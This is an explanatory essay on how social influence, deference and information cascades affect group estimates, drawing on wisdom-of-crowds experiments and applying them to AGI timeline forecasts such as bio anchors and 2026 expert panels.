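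### Does seeing other people's numbers hurt?

The best-known evidence that communication harms crowds comes from Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They tested 144 students at ETH Zurich in sessions of 12, seated in separate cubicles and unable to talk. The students answered six questions on Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the police had registered in 2006, and gave five successive estimates for each. On two questions they saw no one else's answers, on two they saw the group's average after every round, and on two they saw everyone's answers from all previous rounds. They earned the most money for estimates within 10 per cent of the truth.

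When students could see other answers, their estimates moved much closer together and they became more confident, but their groups' errors did not fall significantly. The truth also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range, so an observer needed about one more estimate on each side to capture it than in groups that saw no other answers.

The experiment is weaker evidence that communication damages the group's estimate itself. By the diversity prediction theorem, if variance falls and the group's squared error stays the same, the average individual squared error must fall. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) reports that a later reanalysis confirmed this fall in individual error. Becker's simulations also suggest that the experiment was too small to detect a modest improvement in the groups' estimates.

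Even a neutral-looking summary, such as an average, can steer a group's estimates. In these data, guesses for the population density of Switzerland had an arithmetic mean of 2,644 people per square kilometre because a few were enormous. The true figure was 184 and the median guess was 130. Lorenz and colleagues therefore measured group error with the geometric mean, the exponential of the average logarithm, which was 132. But they showed students the arithmetic mean. Because it was usually far too high and typical guesses were too low, it pulled typical guesses up towards the truth. They attribute a slight decline in group error to this accident.

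### Equal networks and stars

*Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) tested the effect of centralisation with 1,360 people recruited online. In each of 13 trials, 40 people joined a network in which everyone had the same number of connections, and another 40 joined a star, where one randomly chosen person had far more connections than the rest. Participants estimated quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. They then saw the average answer of their connections and could revise twice. Another 320 people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

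In the equal networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43 per cent, as it had in Zurich, but the groups also became more accurate. The error of the group mean fell by 10 per cent, from 0.69 to 0.62 standard deviations of the first answers, and the average individual's error fell by 23 per cent. In the groups whose members revised alone, the mean did not change significantly.

The star networks showed no reliable improvement on average because two effects offset each other. The error of the group mean fell by 43 per cent when the central person's first answer was on the same side of the mean as the truth, and rose by 19 per cent when it was on the other side. The distance between the central person's answer and the group mean had a correlation of 0.92 with the group's movement.

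Under the DeGroot model, equal influence leaves the mean unchanged, so the gain in the equal networks was a surprise. It arose because people with equal connections did not have equal influence. Those with larger initial errors revised their estimates more, with a correlation of 0.41 between error and size of revision. Part of this correlation arises because people far from their neighbours have further to move, but Becker still finds a correlation of 0.25 after allowing for that distance. Madirolas and de Polavieja had found the same pattern in the Zurich data, and their paper, *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, proposes using people's resistance to persuasion to improve a crowd's estimate.

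Sharing estimates can make a group's mean more accurate, even without new information, if the better-informed members move less than the others. Suppose the truth is 50, and one person estimates 50 while another estimates 80. If each moves halfway to the other's number, both say 65 and their mean is still 65. If the accurate person moves only a tenth of the way, to 53, while the other moves halfway, to 65, the mean falls to 59.

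This mechanism works only if accurate people have some sense that they are accurate. If the most stubborn members are the most mistaken, the mean moves away from the truth. In the equal networks, the group's mean improved more on questions where people's errors more strongly predicted how much they revised, with a correlation of 0.71.

### When a dominant voice beats an equal crowd

Golub and Jackson's theorem favours equal influence, but it assumes first estimates that are centred on the truth. Real guesses at positive quantities are often skewed, with many low answers and a few very high ones. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, asked when a group with a dominant member would do better than one without. In their model, one randomly chosen member receives extra weight ω:

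group estimate = ω × (that member's first estimate) + (1 − ω) × (average of all first estimates)

ω ranges from 0, where everyone counts equally, to 1, where one person decides. When guesses have a long right tail, a few extreme answers can pull the equal-weight average far from the truth. A randomly chosen person is unlikely to be one of the extreme guessers, so giving that person extra weight usually moves the estimate closer to the truth. In the Swiss density example, most students guessed well below the absurdly high mean of 2,644, so letting almost any one of them dominate would have improved the group's estimate.

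In simulations with this kind of skew, a dominant voice was more likely to help when estimates were widely spread or too high on average, and more likely to hurt when they were tightly clustered and too low. Almaatouq and colleagues then reanalysed four experiments covering 2,885 people in 99 groups and 54 tasks, including the experiments by Lorenz and by Becker, Brackbill and Centola. For each task, they checked whether a bell curve or a skewed, long-tailed (log-normal) curve fitted the first estimates better. Centralised groups had smaller errors on tasks where the skewed curve fitted better, and decentralised groups had smaller errors on the others.

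The data isolate centralisation less cleanly than the model does. Almaatouq and colleagues treated estimates made before any contact as fully decentralised and those made afterwards as more centralised, so the comparison is partly between people who had communicated and people who had not. There is also little reason to rely on a dominant voice to correct for extreme guesses when a median is available. On the Swiss density question, the median was 130 without anyone dominating, already close to the true value of 184.

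### The truth-side share

Skew determines what proportion of members are on the same side of the mean as the truth. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2021) calls this proportion φ, the truth-side share, and uses it to predict whether discussion will improve the group's estimate.

Let H be the first estimate of a dominant member, L the average first estimate of the other N − 1 members, and C the weight of the dominant member in the final estimate. The group's mean is then

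before: H/N + (N − 1)L/N

after: CH + (1 − C)L

Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

after − before = ω(H − before), where ω = (NC − 1)/(N − 1)

The mean therefore moves a fraction ω of the way towards the dominant member's estimate, where ω is the extra weight in the previous formula. If H and the truth are on opposite sides of the mean, the group's error grows. If they are on the same side, the error shrinks, unless the mean moves past the truth and ends up farther from it than it started. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát disregard overshooting because groups in the star experiments moved only part of the way towards the centre. If influence is also unrelated to accuracy, the chance that the dominant member improves the group's estimate is φ.

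Suppose ten people forecast a benchmark score of 20, 25, 25, 30, 30, 30, 35, 40, 60 and 85 per cent. Their mean is 38. If the true score turns out to be 70, only the people who said 40, 60 and 85 are on its side of the mean, so φ is 0.3. If the true score is 25, the other seven are on its side and φ is 0.7. Now let one of the ten dominate with a weight of 0.4, which makes ω one-third:

| Dominant member's forecast | People with this forecast | New mean | Error if truth is 70 (was 32) | Error if truth is 25 (was 13) |
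|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 32.0 | 38.0 | 7.0 |
| 25 | 2 | 33.7 | 36.3 | 8.7 |
| 30 | 3 | 35.3 | 34.7 | 10.3 |
| 35 | 1 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 12.0 |
| 40 | 1 | 38.7 | 31.3 | 13.7 |
| 60 | 1 | 45.3 | 24.7 | 20.3 |
| 85 | 1 | 53.7 | 16.3 | 28.7 |

If the truth is 70, seven of the ten members would make the group's estimate worse if they dominated the discussion. A dominant member who forecast 30, the most common answer, would move the mean from 38 to 35.3. The person who forecast 85 would move it to 53.7 and nearly halve the error, but has only a one in ten chance of being the dominant member.

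φ can overstate the chance of improvement because the mean can move past the truth. If the truth were 42, φ would still be 0.3, but the person who said 85 would move the mean from 4 points too low to almost 12 points too high, so only two of the ten people would improve the estimate.

A high φ also does not mean that a dominant voice reduces error on average, because φ measures how often the group improves but not by how much. When the truth is 70, the seven harmful voices each add between 1 and 6 points of error, while the best of the helpful ones removes nearly 16, and the average error over all ten possibilities is still 32. Giving extra weight to a random member does raise the expected squared error, by ω² times the variance of the forecasts (here 356/9, or about 40), wherever the truth lies. With the truth at 25, it rises from 169 to 209, even though seven of the ten voices would help.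 Equal weights are therefore better than a randomly chosen leader for anyone who cares most about avoiding large errors, even when φ is high.

### Discussion against numeric exchange

In an open discussion, talkative or persuasive people can gain almost unlimited influence. In numeric exchange, members see each other's numbers but do not talk, which limits this influence, although stubborn members still gain some. The Delphi method, which collects repeated rounds of anonymous estimates and shows members a summary between rounds, is usually close to numeric exchange. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát predicted that φ would matter more in discussion than in numeric exchange, so discussion would do better when φ is above one half and numeric exchange would do better when it is below.

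They registered the prediction in advance and tested it on 4,000 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each person joined a group of 20 and answered one of ten questions, such as the auction price of a Van Gogh drawing or the number of attacks on civilians in Yemen in a year. In 100 groups, members gave an estimate, talked in a chatroom for three minutes and answered again. In the other 100, members saw a list of everyone's estimates and the average, and revised their own four times. Both formats took four and a half minutes, and participants earned more for accurate answers.

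The percentages of groups whose mean moved closer to the truth were as follows. The earlier experiments are the ones by Lorenz, by Becker and by Gürçay and their colleagues, which Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát reanalysed:

| | Discussion | Numeric exchange |
|---|---|---|
| New experiment, φ above one half | 69% | 49% |
| New experiment, φ below one half | 40% | 44% |
| Earlier experiments, φ above one half | 66% | 63% |
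| Earlier experiments, φ below one half | 36% | 58% |

The discussion results support the prediction well. In both data sets, groups that talked improved much more often when most members were on the same side as the true value. Neither discussion nor numeric exchange helped reliably overall. In the new experiment, discussion improved 54 per cent of groups and numeric exchange 45 per cent, both consistent with chance.

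The evidence on which format to choose is much weaker. When φ was below one half, numeric exchange beat discussion by only 4 percentage points in the new experiment, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.82). When φ was above one half, discussion did better by a larger but still uncertain margin (p = 0.06). The earlier experiments show a clear advantage for numeric exchange when most members were on the wrong side, but none of them tested both formats, so differences in questions or procedures could explain that advantage.

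The evidence that φ matters little for numeric exchange is also weaker than the table suggests. When Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát used the exact value of φ instead of splitting groups at one half, φ predicted improvement in both formats. In the new experiment, the estimated effects were 4.1 for discussion and 3.1 for numeric exchange, with standard errors above 1, so the two are hard to tell apart. The 100 groups in each format also shared just ten questions, so the experiment sampled far fewer kinds of problem than groups.

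The idea that individuals steer discussions is better supported. Groups were significantly more likely to improve when the initial estimate of the person who sent the most messages was on the same side of the group's mean as the truth. Talkative people were hardly more accurate than quiet ones (the correlation was just 0.05), so the direction of their influence was close to random. But a direct test of whether φ mattered more in groups with more unequal participation was inconclusive. Message counts are a rough measure of influence, since one persuasive message can have more effect than ten others.

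The new experiment also did not reproduce the gains that Becker, Brackbill and Centola had found from numeric exchange. Groups again improved when their less accurate members revised more and got worse when their more accurate members did, but the more accurate members did not consistently revise less. Numeric exchange is therefore a safer format only for questions on which more accurate people are also more confident.

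### What would differ among AI forecasters

All these experiments used questions with known answers that most people could attempt within a minute. The participants were mostly anonymous strangers, and their influence depended on either chance or how much they talked. AI forecasters may know one another's work, argue for months and wait years for an outcome. Their influence depends partly on reputation, and who they defer to matters more than how much each person writes.

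A group can estimate more accurately when its more skilled members have more influence. Moussaïd, Noriega Campero and Almaatouq (2018), in *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions*, simulated groups of three whose members spoke in turn. Equal influence worked best when all three were equally skilled. With one good estimator and two poor ones, the group did best when the good estimator ignored the others and they moved nine-tenths of the way towards the good estimator's number. But the simulated groups learned whom to trust from the results of 100 successive discussions. AGI forecasters have no such series of results, though benchmark questions provide some feedback.

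Even when people get feedback, they may credit the wrong person. In the same simulations, members who spoke later gained influence because their estimates already reflected what others had said. An AI forecaster who publishes after reading everyone else's forecasts could likewise look more skilled than the people whose work they used.

Forecasters can also exchange evidence, which the DeGroot model leaves out. Someone who knows of an unpublished result can move a group's estimate closer to the truth and beyond the range of its first estimates, which no weighted average of those estimates can do. Stafford, in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, describes a 2018 study in which groups of five that talked outperformed the average of a much larger number of people answering alone. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports that groups of language models have also gained from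 deliberating. Sharing reasons might make φ a poor guide, because a member with good evidence could persuade a majority that started on the wrong side.

Many people who end up with a view on AI timelines did not start with one. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues) extends the DeGroot model to groups in which only some members begin with information. In this model, an informed person's influence is roughly proportional to the number of uninformed people who first hear about the matter through them. In the worst case, which a 2016 draft of the paper calls a belief dictatorship, the whole network ends up with one person's initial view, even though others also had information. A widely read early forecast could gain this kind of influence over newcomers even if it were no more accurate than other forecasts.

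The direction of skew also affects whether a dominant voice helps, and it differs between benchmark scores and dates. Forecasts of a score often include a few high values, as in the example with ten people. If such a group understates progress, the truth is above the mean, where fewer than half of the members are, so a random dominant voice will usually make the estimate worse. Forecasts of a date often include a few very late values. Suppose five people answer 2030, 2032, 2035, 2043 and 2100, with a mean of 2048, and the event happens in 2035. This group has also understated progress, but four of its five members are on the truth's side of the mean, so φ is 0.8 and a random dominant voice is likely to help.

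This applies to means, but AI surveys usually report medians. About half of a group lies on each side of its median, so a randomly chosen dominant member has a roughly even chance of pulling the median toward the true answer, whatever the skew. No one can calculate φ for an open question, because it depends on the answer. A panel could estimate it from the shape of its forecasts and the direction of its past errors, but the accuracy of that estimate would depend on how well the panel knows its own bias.

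The experiments also began with answers that people gave before seeing anyone else's. Panels of AI forecasters rarely start that way. Before the first round, members may have spent years reading the same forecasts and one another's arguments, which may already have moved their average estimate. Comparing the first round with the last would then measure only the effect of the panel's own discussion.

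## Deference and repeated evidence in AI timelines

Many people who give a date for AGI are passing on someone else's estimate, so a hundred stated dates may reflect only a few people's evidence. Deference means adopting another person's estimate, or moving towards it, because of who holds it. Herding occurs when a group's estimates move together more than the members' separate evidence warrants. Deference often causes herding, but other pressures can too, such as a stock analyst's wish not to be wrong alone. In an information cascade, people speak one after another, and each has good reason to follow the earlier speakers and set aside private evidence.

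### How a cascade starts

The economists Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published the standard cascade models in 1992. In a simple version, AGI will arrive either early (before 2040) or late, and the two are initially equally likely. Each forecaster has private evidence that points to the right answer 60 per cent of the time. Forecasters take turns naming the more probable answer, having heard all earlier answers but not the evidence behind them. If the two answers are equally probable, they go by their own evidence.

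1. The first forecaster's evidence points to early, so the first forecaster says "early".
2. The second forecaster's evidence agrees, so the second also says "early". Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so listeners can infer odds of 2.25 to 1, or a 69 per cent chance of early.
3. The third forecaster's evidence points to late. That cuts the odds to 1.5 to 1, which still leaves a 60 per cent chance of early, so the third says "early" too.
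4. The fourth forecaster knows that the third would have said "early" whatever the evidence. The third statement therefore adds nothing, and the fourth is in the same position as the third was.

If the first two forecasters both say "early", everyone afterwards says "early" too, even if all their private evidence points to late. The first two are both right with probability 0.36 and both wrong with probability 0.16. If they disagree, their evidence cancels and the process starts again with the next two. A cascade therefore settles on the wrong answer 0.16/0.52, or 31 per cent, of the time, and on average it uses the evidence of fewer than four people. If 101 forecasters voted only on their own evidence, the majority would be wrong only about 2 per cent of the time.

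A listener who hears ten forecasters in a row say "early" should still give "early" a 69 per cent chance. One who mistakes the ten statements for independent evidence would calculate odds of 1.5¹⁰, about 58 to 1, and be 98 per cent sure. Cascades are also fragile, because a single piece of public evidence for "late", no more reliable than any forecaster's private evidence, is enough for the next forecaster whose private evidence favours "late" to say "late".

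AI forecasters can give probabilities instead of choosing between two answers, which makes strict cascades less likely. The third forecaster would say 60 per cent, but would have said 77 per cent if their evidence had pointed to early, so listeners could work out what the evidence was. Cascades need less precise statements, such as "short timelines", or decisions such as whether to fund a project. But even with exact numbers, people can count the same evidence twice if they don't know where the numbers came from.

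### Ten people and a survey

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* (2022), Sam Clarke suspected that few people who reported timelines had formed their own view, and that everyone was treating the others' views as independent when they all came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Clarke expected that hearing the same answers repeatedly would make people too confident in their dates and lead them to believe that the community had largely settled the question. People who talked to each other most might also converge for no good reason.

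Suppose 200 people each repeat the estimate of one of ten independent forecasters. If each forecaster has 20 followers, the average of the 200 statements is only as precise as an average of ten independent estimates. If half of the 200 follow one forecaster and the rest divide evenly among the other nine, the average is only as precise as one of about 3.6 independent estimates. In practice, the ten may also have read each other's forecasts, which would lower the number further.

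Clarke does not count being persuaded by an argument as deference. A commenter replied that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. Someone who hears technical reasons for a date hears only the reasons the speaker selected, and may accept the date mainly out of trust in the speaker.

In October 2022, Clarke ran a survey on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people often discuss AI risk. The 91 respondents named, in order, the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. The two most common answers were the respondent's own view and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, and each came up at least twice as often as any answer besides these two. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone below them. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one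 for a third changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

The result supports Clarke's claim that a few people had great influence, but many respondents said they relied on their own judgment. Some may have overstated their independence. One respondent later suspected that their view, which had felt independent, was heavily influenced by Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates, which they had picked up from people around them.

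Anyone could answer the survey, so the 91 respondents may not represent the two sites' users, let alone AI researchers. The survey had no question about how much weight respondents gave each person, or whom those people deferred to in turn. It ran just before the release of ChatGPT, so respondents would probably name different people today.

### Bio anchors as a shared source

Several of the people respondents named drew on the same work. Clarke's analysis grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. "Bio anchors", a model that Cotra published in 2020, was central to the group. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defended the model as useful for setting limits on the date, though he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. A respondent who named both Cotra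 and Karnofsky was therefore partly naming the same source twice.

The model estimates the computation needed to train an AGI, using comparisons such as the computing capacity of the human brain. It then estimates the growth of "effective compute", which is the computation available for training multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. The model projected that effective compute would reach the required amount around the 2050s, making AGI possible.

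In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander attributes most of the error in Cotra's Bio Anchors model to one parameter, the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200 per cent. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, the model underestimated the growth of effective compute, which was 10.7-fold a year rather than 3.6-fold. The error about algorithms accounts for about three-quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale.

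Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was one paper on image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for AGI, partly because researchers could not directly optimise for something no one had built yet. For the older evidence, she relied on a summary by Christiano, whom survey respondents later named as a separate authority.

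A simplified calculation shows how such an error reaches everyone who uses the model. If effective compute grows at a constant rate from 2020, the number of years to AGI is the required increase in powers of ten divided by the logarithm (base 10) of the annual growth. Suppose three people accept the model's growth rate but disagree about how much more effective compute AGI needs:

| Increase needed | Date at 3.6-fold growth | Date at 10.7-fold growth |
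|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 2038 | 2030 |
| 10¹² | 2042 | 2032 |
| 10¹⁴ | 2045 | 2034 |

The three people seem to disagree, but the low growth rate makes all three of their dates 8 to 11 years too late. Averaging the dates would reduce errors from their views of the brain, but the average would still be too late. Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, moved the median from 2053 to 2043 but also underestimated algorithmic progress. With growth figures from Epoch AI, the same model gives 2030.

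Critics had spotted the weakness in the forecast of algorithmic progress. A blogger known as Nostalgebraist pointed out that it rested on one paper, and Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the evaluation group Apollo Research, argued two years after publication that algorithms would improve faster than it assumed. Another weak input, Cotra's estimate of how far AI fell short of the brain's efficiency, got less attention. It drew on comparisons between technology and biology, such as dialysis machines and kidneys. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander relays David Schneider-Joseph's objection that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Alexander, who had written about the model at length, had not heard the point before and wondered whether everyone had missed it.

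Yudkowsky had rejected the whole method because he did not trust the biological comparisons and expected new techniques to make the calculation obsolete. Alexander thinks no such shift in technique has happened, though another critic counts the reasoning models of 2024 as one. Either way, Yudkowsky seems to have been right that the dates were too late.

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky argued that Open Philanthropy's mistaken views had controlled its funding, and asked for evidence that anyone with shorter timelines had had real power over grants. A researcher from a centre that Open Philanthropy had funded agreed that the organisation's median timeline was about 30 years in 2020, but doubted that this much affected its technical grants. The researcher said people would have acted on short timelines anyway because those scenarios were easier to influence.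 The researcher also said an Open Philanthropy employee had refused to reveal a belief for fear that grantees would conform to it. The researcher thought that many people had deferred to Open Philanthropy because of its reputation for good thinking, that others had deferred to Yudkowsky for similar reasons, and that both groups underestimated how much they deferred.

In another reply, a commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this confidential. They feared that talking openly would draw others into AI without making them worry about its risks. If such confidentiality was common, outsiders who deferred to public statements were missing some of the evidence for short timelines.

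A commenter on Astral Codex Ten offered a different explanation for the late date: social pressure had largely determined the conclusion. The commenter suggested that if the algorithm figure had been higher, Cotra might have adjusted another input to keep the result respectable, without meaning to deceive. When Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she attributed the change mostly to thinking and talking with people, not to events. Alexander replied that Cotra had little choice of evidence on algorithms, and that even a generous reading of the main paper would have given a date far too late. The commenter answered that the 2022 revision changed about five other things, so the original model could reasonably have produced an earlier date. The dispute is hard to settle because no one can observe what Cotra would have done with a different figure.

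### Why forecasters' dates move together

Well-known forecasters have repeatedly revised their AGI dates in the same direction at about the same time. In 2023 and 2024, most of those who had published at least two dates by April 2026 moved their dates earlier. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus crowd all moved theirs later, while Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The forecasters define AGI differently, so the directions of these changes are more reliable than comparisons between their dates.

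One explanation is that everyone saw the same news. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, lists many examples, including coding agents that suddenly became useful in late 2025 and a steep rise in AI revenue. Wiblin, a podcast host, brought his timeline forward by about a year and thought this was typical of the people he read.

News that forecasters shared explains the shift to later dates in 2025 less well. On Epoch AI's index of about 40 benchmarks, AI improved two to three times faster from September 2024 through 2025 than it had before. Wiblin notes that moods about AI have swung somewhat independently of technical progress, and that the public treated GPT-5 as a flop even though it was on trend. Some real evidence did support later dates. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) relays a comment to *The Guardian* by Malcolm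 Murray, an AI risk expert, that many people had lengthened their timelines after realising how uneven AI's performance was. Lifland moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025 after corrections to a timelines model he had worked on, which were neither news about AI nor deference.

The other explanation is that forecasters influence each other, and there is direct evidence of this. Redwood Research's post *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland, among others, for comments or discussion. In 2026 Kokotajlo assumed slower growth in AI's speed-up of coding than he thought the data suggested, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher. After Cotra gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, other forecasters told her it seemed a bit high. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten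 months early* (2026), she writes that 10 per cent felt about right again after a new model completed software tasks that take people about 12 hours. This was in February, and her median forecast for the end of the year had been 24 hours.

A single revision can reflect both evidence and deference. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They define an automated coder as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. Most of their reasons were new measurements by METR, but they also gave a little weight to company researchers who expected automation even sooner.

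The gap between two forecasters' dates is a rough clue to whether they were influenced more by each other or by the same news. The gap shrinks if they move towards each other, while shared news can shift both dates without changing it. Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved by about a year and a half, and the gap between them shrank only slightly, from a little over two years to two. This fits shared news better than mutual convergence, but their dates could also have moved this way if both had followed the same third person.

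In November 2026 the project's forecasters again shifted their timelines together, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect AI able to replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, who had previously expected this soonest, had given it only even odds of arriving before 2029. METR's estimate may be the best evidence available, but METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Agreement among forecasters who rely on the estimate does little to guard against an error in it, as with the growth rate in bio anchors.

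Better records could help show whether forecasters revised their dates because of news or because of each other. A panel could collect each member's predicted date privately just after a major AI release, then show members each other's dates and ask again. The change from members' earlier dates would mostly measure the effect of the news, and the change after they saw each other's dates would measure influence. Showing the dates to only a random half of the panel would make the test stronger, since later news would affect both halves. Existing forecasts could also help if researchers knew when each person had revised and whom they had read. If one forecaster's revisions regularly predicted their readers' revisions weeks later, with no new evidence in between, shared news would be a poor explanation.

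### What earnings forecasts add

Researchers can check forecasts of company earnings against thousands of known outcomes. In *Experts' earning forecasts*, Guedj and Bouchaud compared analysts' forecasts with the results of American, European, British and Japanese companies from 1987 to 2004. The analysts' average forecast a year ahead was no more accurate than assuming earnings would stay the same, and was more biased towards optimism.

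Guedj and Bouchaud conclude that only copying can explain why the analysts disagreed so much less than they erred, because if they had interpreted ambiguous information independently, their forecasts should have differed by about as much as they erred. That inference is too strong, because reliance on the same rosy information from the companies could also have correlated the analysts' errors enough to produce this gap. In a large group whose members' errors all have correlation ρ, the average forecast typically misses by √(ρ/(1 − ρ)) times the spread of the forecasts. An error three times the spread implies a correlation of 0.9, and one ten times the spread implies 0.99.

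Disagreement among the analysts was still somewhat useful as a warning, since it correlated with the size of the error at 0.46. The pattern was also weaker for European companies than for American ones, perhaps because their analysts came from more varied backgrounds. AGI forecasters as a whole disagree much more than these analysts did, with medians ranging from the late 2020s to 2050, so the closest parallel is with small circles of forecasters who share models and read each other's drafts. Those circles have less chance to correct themselves than the analysts, who learn the true earnings every year.

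### When deference helps

Individuals can often make their most accurate estimates by deferring to experts. Suppose an expert's date for AGI is typically off by 5 years and a newcomer's by 15, and their errors are independent. The newcomer does best by weighting each estimate in inverse proportion to the square of its typical error, which means moving 90 per cent of the way to the expert's date. This reduces the newcomer's typical error from 15 years to about 4.7, slightly less than the expert's.

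If 20 newcomers defer to the same expert and report only the dates they reach, the average of those dates is typically off by 4.5 years, because the expert's estimate makes up 90 per cent of it. If they report their own views instead, a reader can average those and combine the result with the expert's date, which reduces the typical error to 2.8 years. The newcomers can still act on the dates they reached by deferring, as long as they also report their own views.

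Clarke recommends that forecasters say whom they defer to and how, for example that a date comes from Cotra or from putting their own numbers into the bio anchors model. Some forecasters already publish probabilities close to their own views to avoid deference cascades. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* pointed out that it is difficult to keep one's own view separate from a view that defers to others, because the two tend to blend over time. Writing down a date before reading anyone else's would help, though few people who follow AI closely can still do that for AGI.

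## How the choice of people and questions shifts the answer

The choice of whom to ask and how to word the question can bias a group's estimate even if its members have never communicated, and adding respondents doesn't reduce this bias. The bias can come from a selection effect, where people with certain views are more likely to end up in the group, or from a framing effect, where people answer the same question differently depending on its wording.

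Suppose 200 of a field's 1,000 researchers expect AGI in 2032 and the other 800 expect it in 2060, so their average date is 2054. A survey goes to all of them, but 40 per cent of the first group reply and only 10 per cent of the second. That makes 80 replies from each group, with an average of 2046. The survey's average is eight years earlier than the field's, though if AGI arrives in 2035, it will be closer to the actual date than the average from a perfectly representative sample.

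### What the groups polled in 2026 were forecasting

Forecasts of advanced AI made in 2026 differ by decades. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave its forecasts in April and May, and the AI Futures Project published new ones in November. In between, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the expectations of Anthropic staff with those of US adults. Anthropic published the study.

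| Group | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's experts | AGI: a system on sale that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at limited cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median of 2050 |
| Panel's superforecasters | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median of 2047 |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher: AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI | Likely in 2027 |
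| AI Futures Project | Top-expert-dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Anthropic staff | AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% |
| US adults | The same | 39% |

The panel's 2050 date is easy to misread because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, on that assumption, experts gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying these by the 80 per cent chance that AGI arrives this century gives about 20, 40 and 60 per cent, so the overall chance reaches one half around 2057. These overall figures are approximate because they treat the medians of separate answers as one person's view.

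The panel's report is also unclear about how it defines AGI. The main text uses the 90th-percentile standard, but a footnote describes AGI as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Anyone who had the footnote's standard in mind was estimating the date of a harder milestone.

Differences in definition do not explain why the AI Futures Project's dates are so much earlier. Its top-expert-dominating AI would have to be more capable than the panel's AGI, yet the project gives it a roughly even chance of arriving before 2028. The panel's definition also includes conditions on price and commercial availability, so a system that a company built and kept private would meet only the project's definition. But the company would have to keep it private for a decade or more to account for the gap.

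The project's forecasts for 2027 also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, while the panel's dates allow for one. If the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 is 50 per cent without a slowdown, the panel's figure of 20 per cent by 2039 would require at least a 60 per cent chance of a slowdown lasting more than a decade.

News explains only part of the gap. The panel's survey closed in May, six months before METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive model had given a chance of under 4 per cent to a speed-up that large by November. But *Quickly, There’s No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Lifland as saying that his median for a superhuman AI researcher had been about 2030 before the report. The news therefore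 moved his median by about three years, but it was already some two decades earlier than the panel's. A superhuman AI researcher is a narrower milestone than AGI, but the project expects that such a system would soon build more general ones.

Within the panel, the choice of group mattered less. Experts and superforecasters differed by only three years on AGI, and neither group was consistently more cautious. Superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2037. But superforecasters expected AI to have slightly less impact by 2040 than experts did (7.89 against 8.06 on a ten-point scale of technologies' importance).

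### Belief, money or better information

People who think AI will soon transform the world have more reason to spend their careers forecasting it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the organisations most alarmed about AI as a small world whose premises are hotly contested. Two of its best-known forecasters, Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, are married to each other. If a shared premise attracted people to this circle, their agreement on it is weak evidence that it is true.

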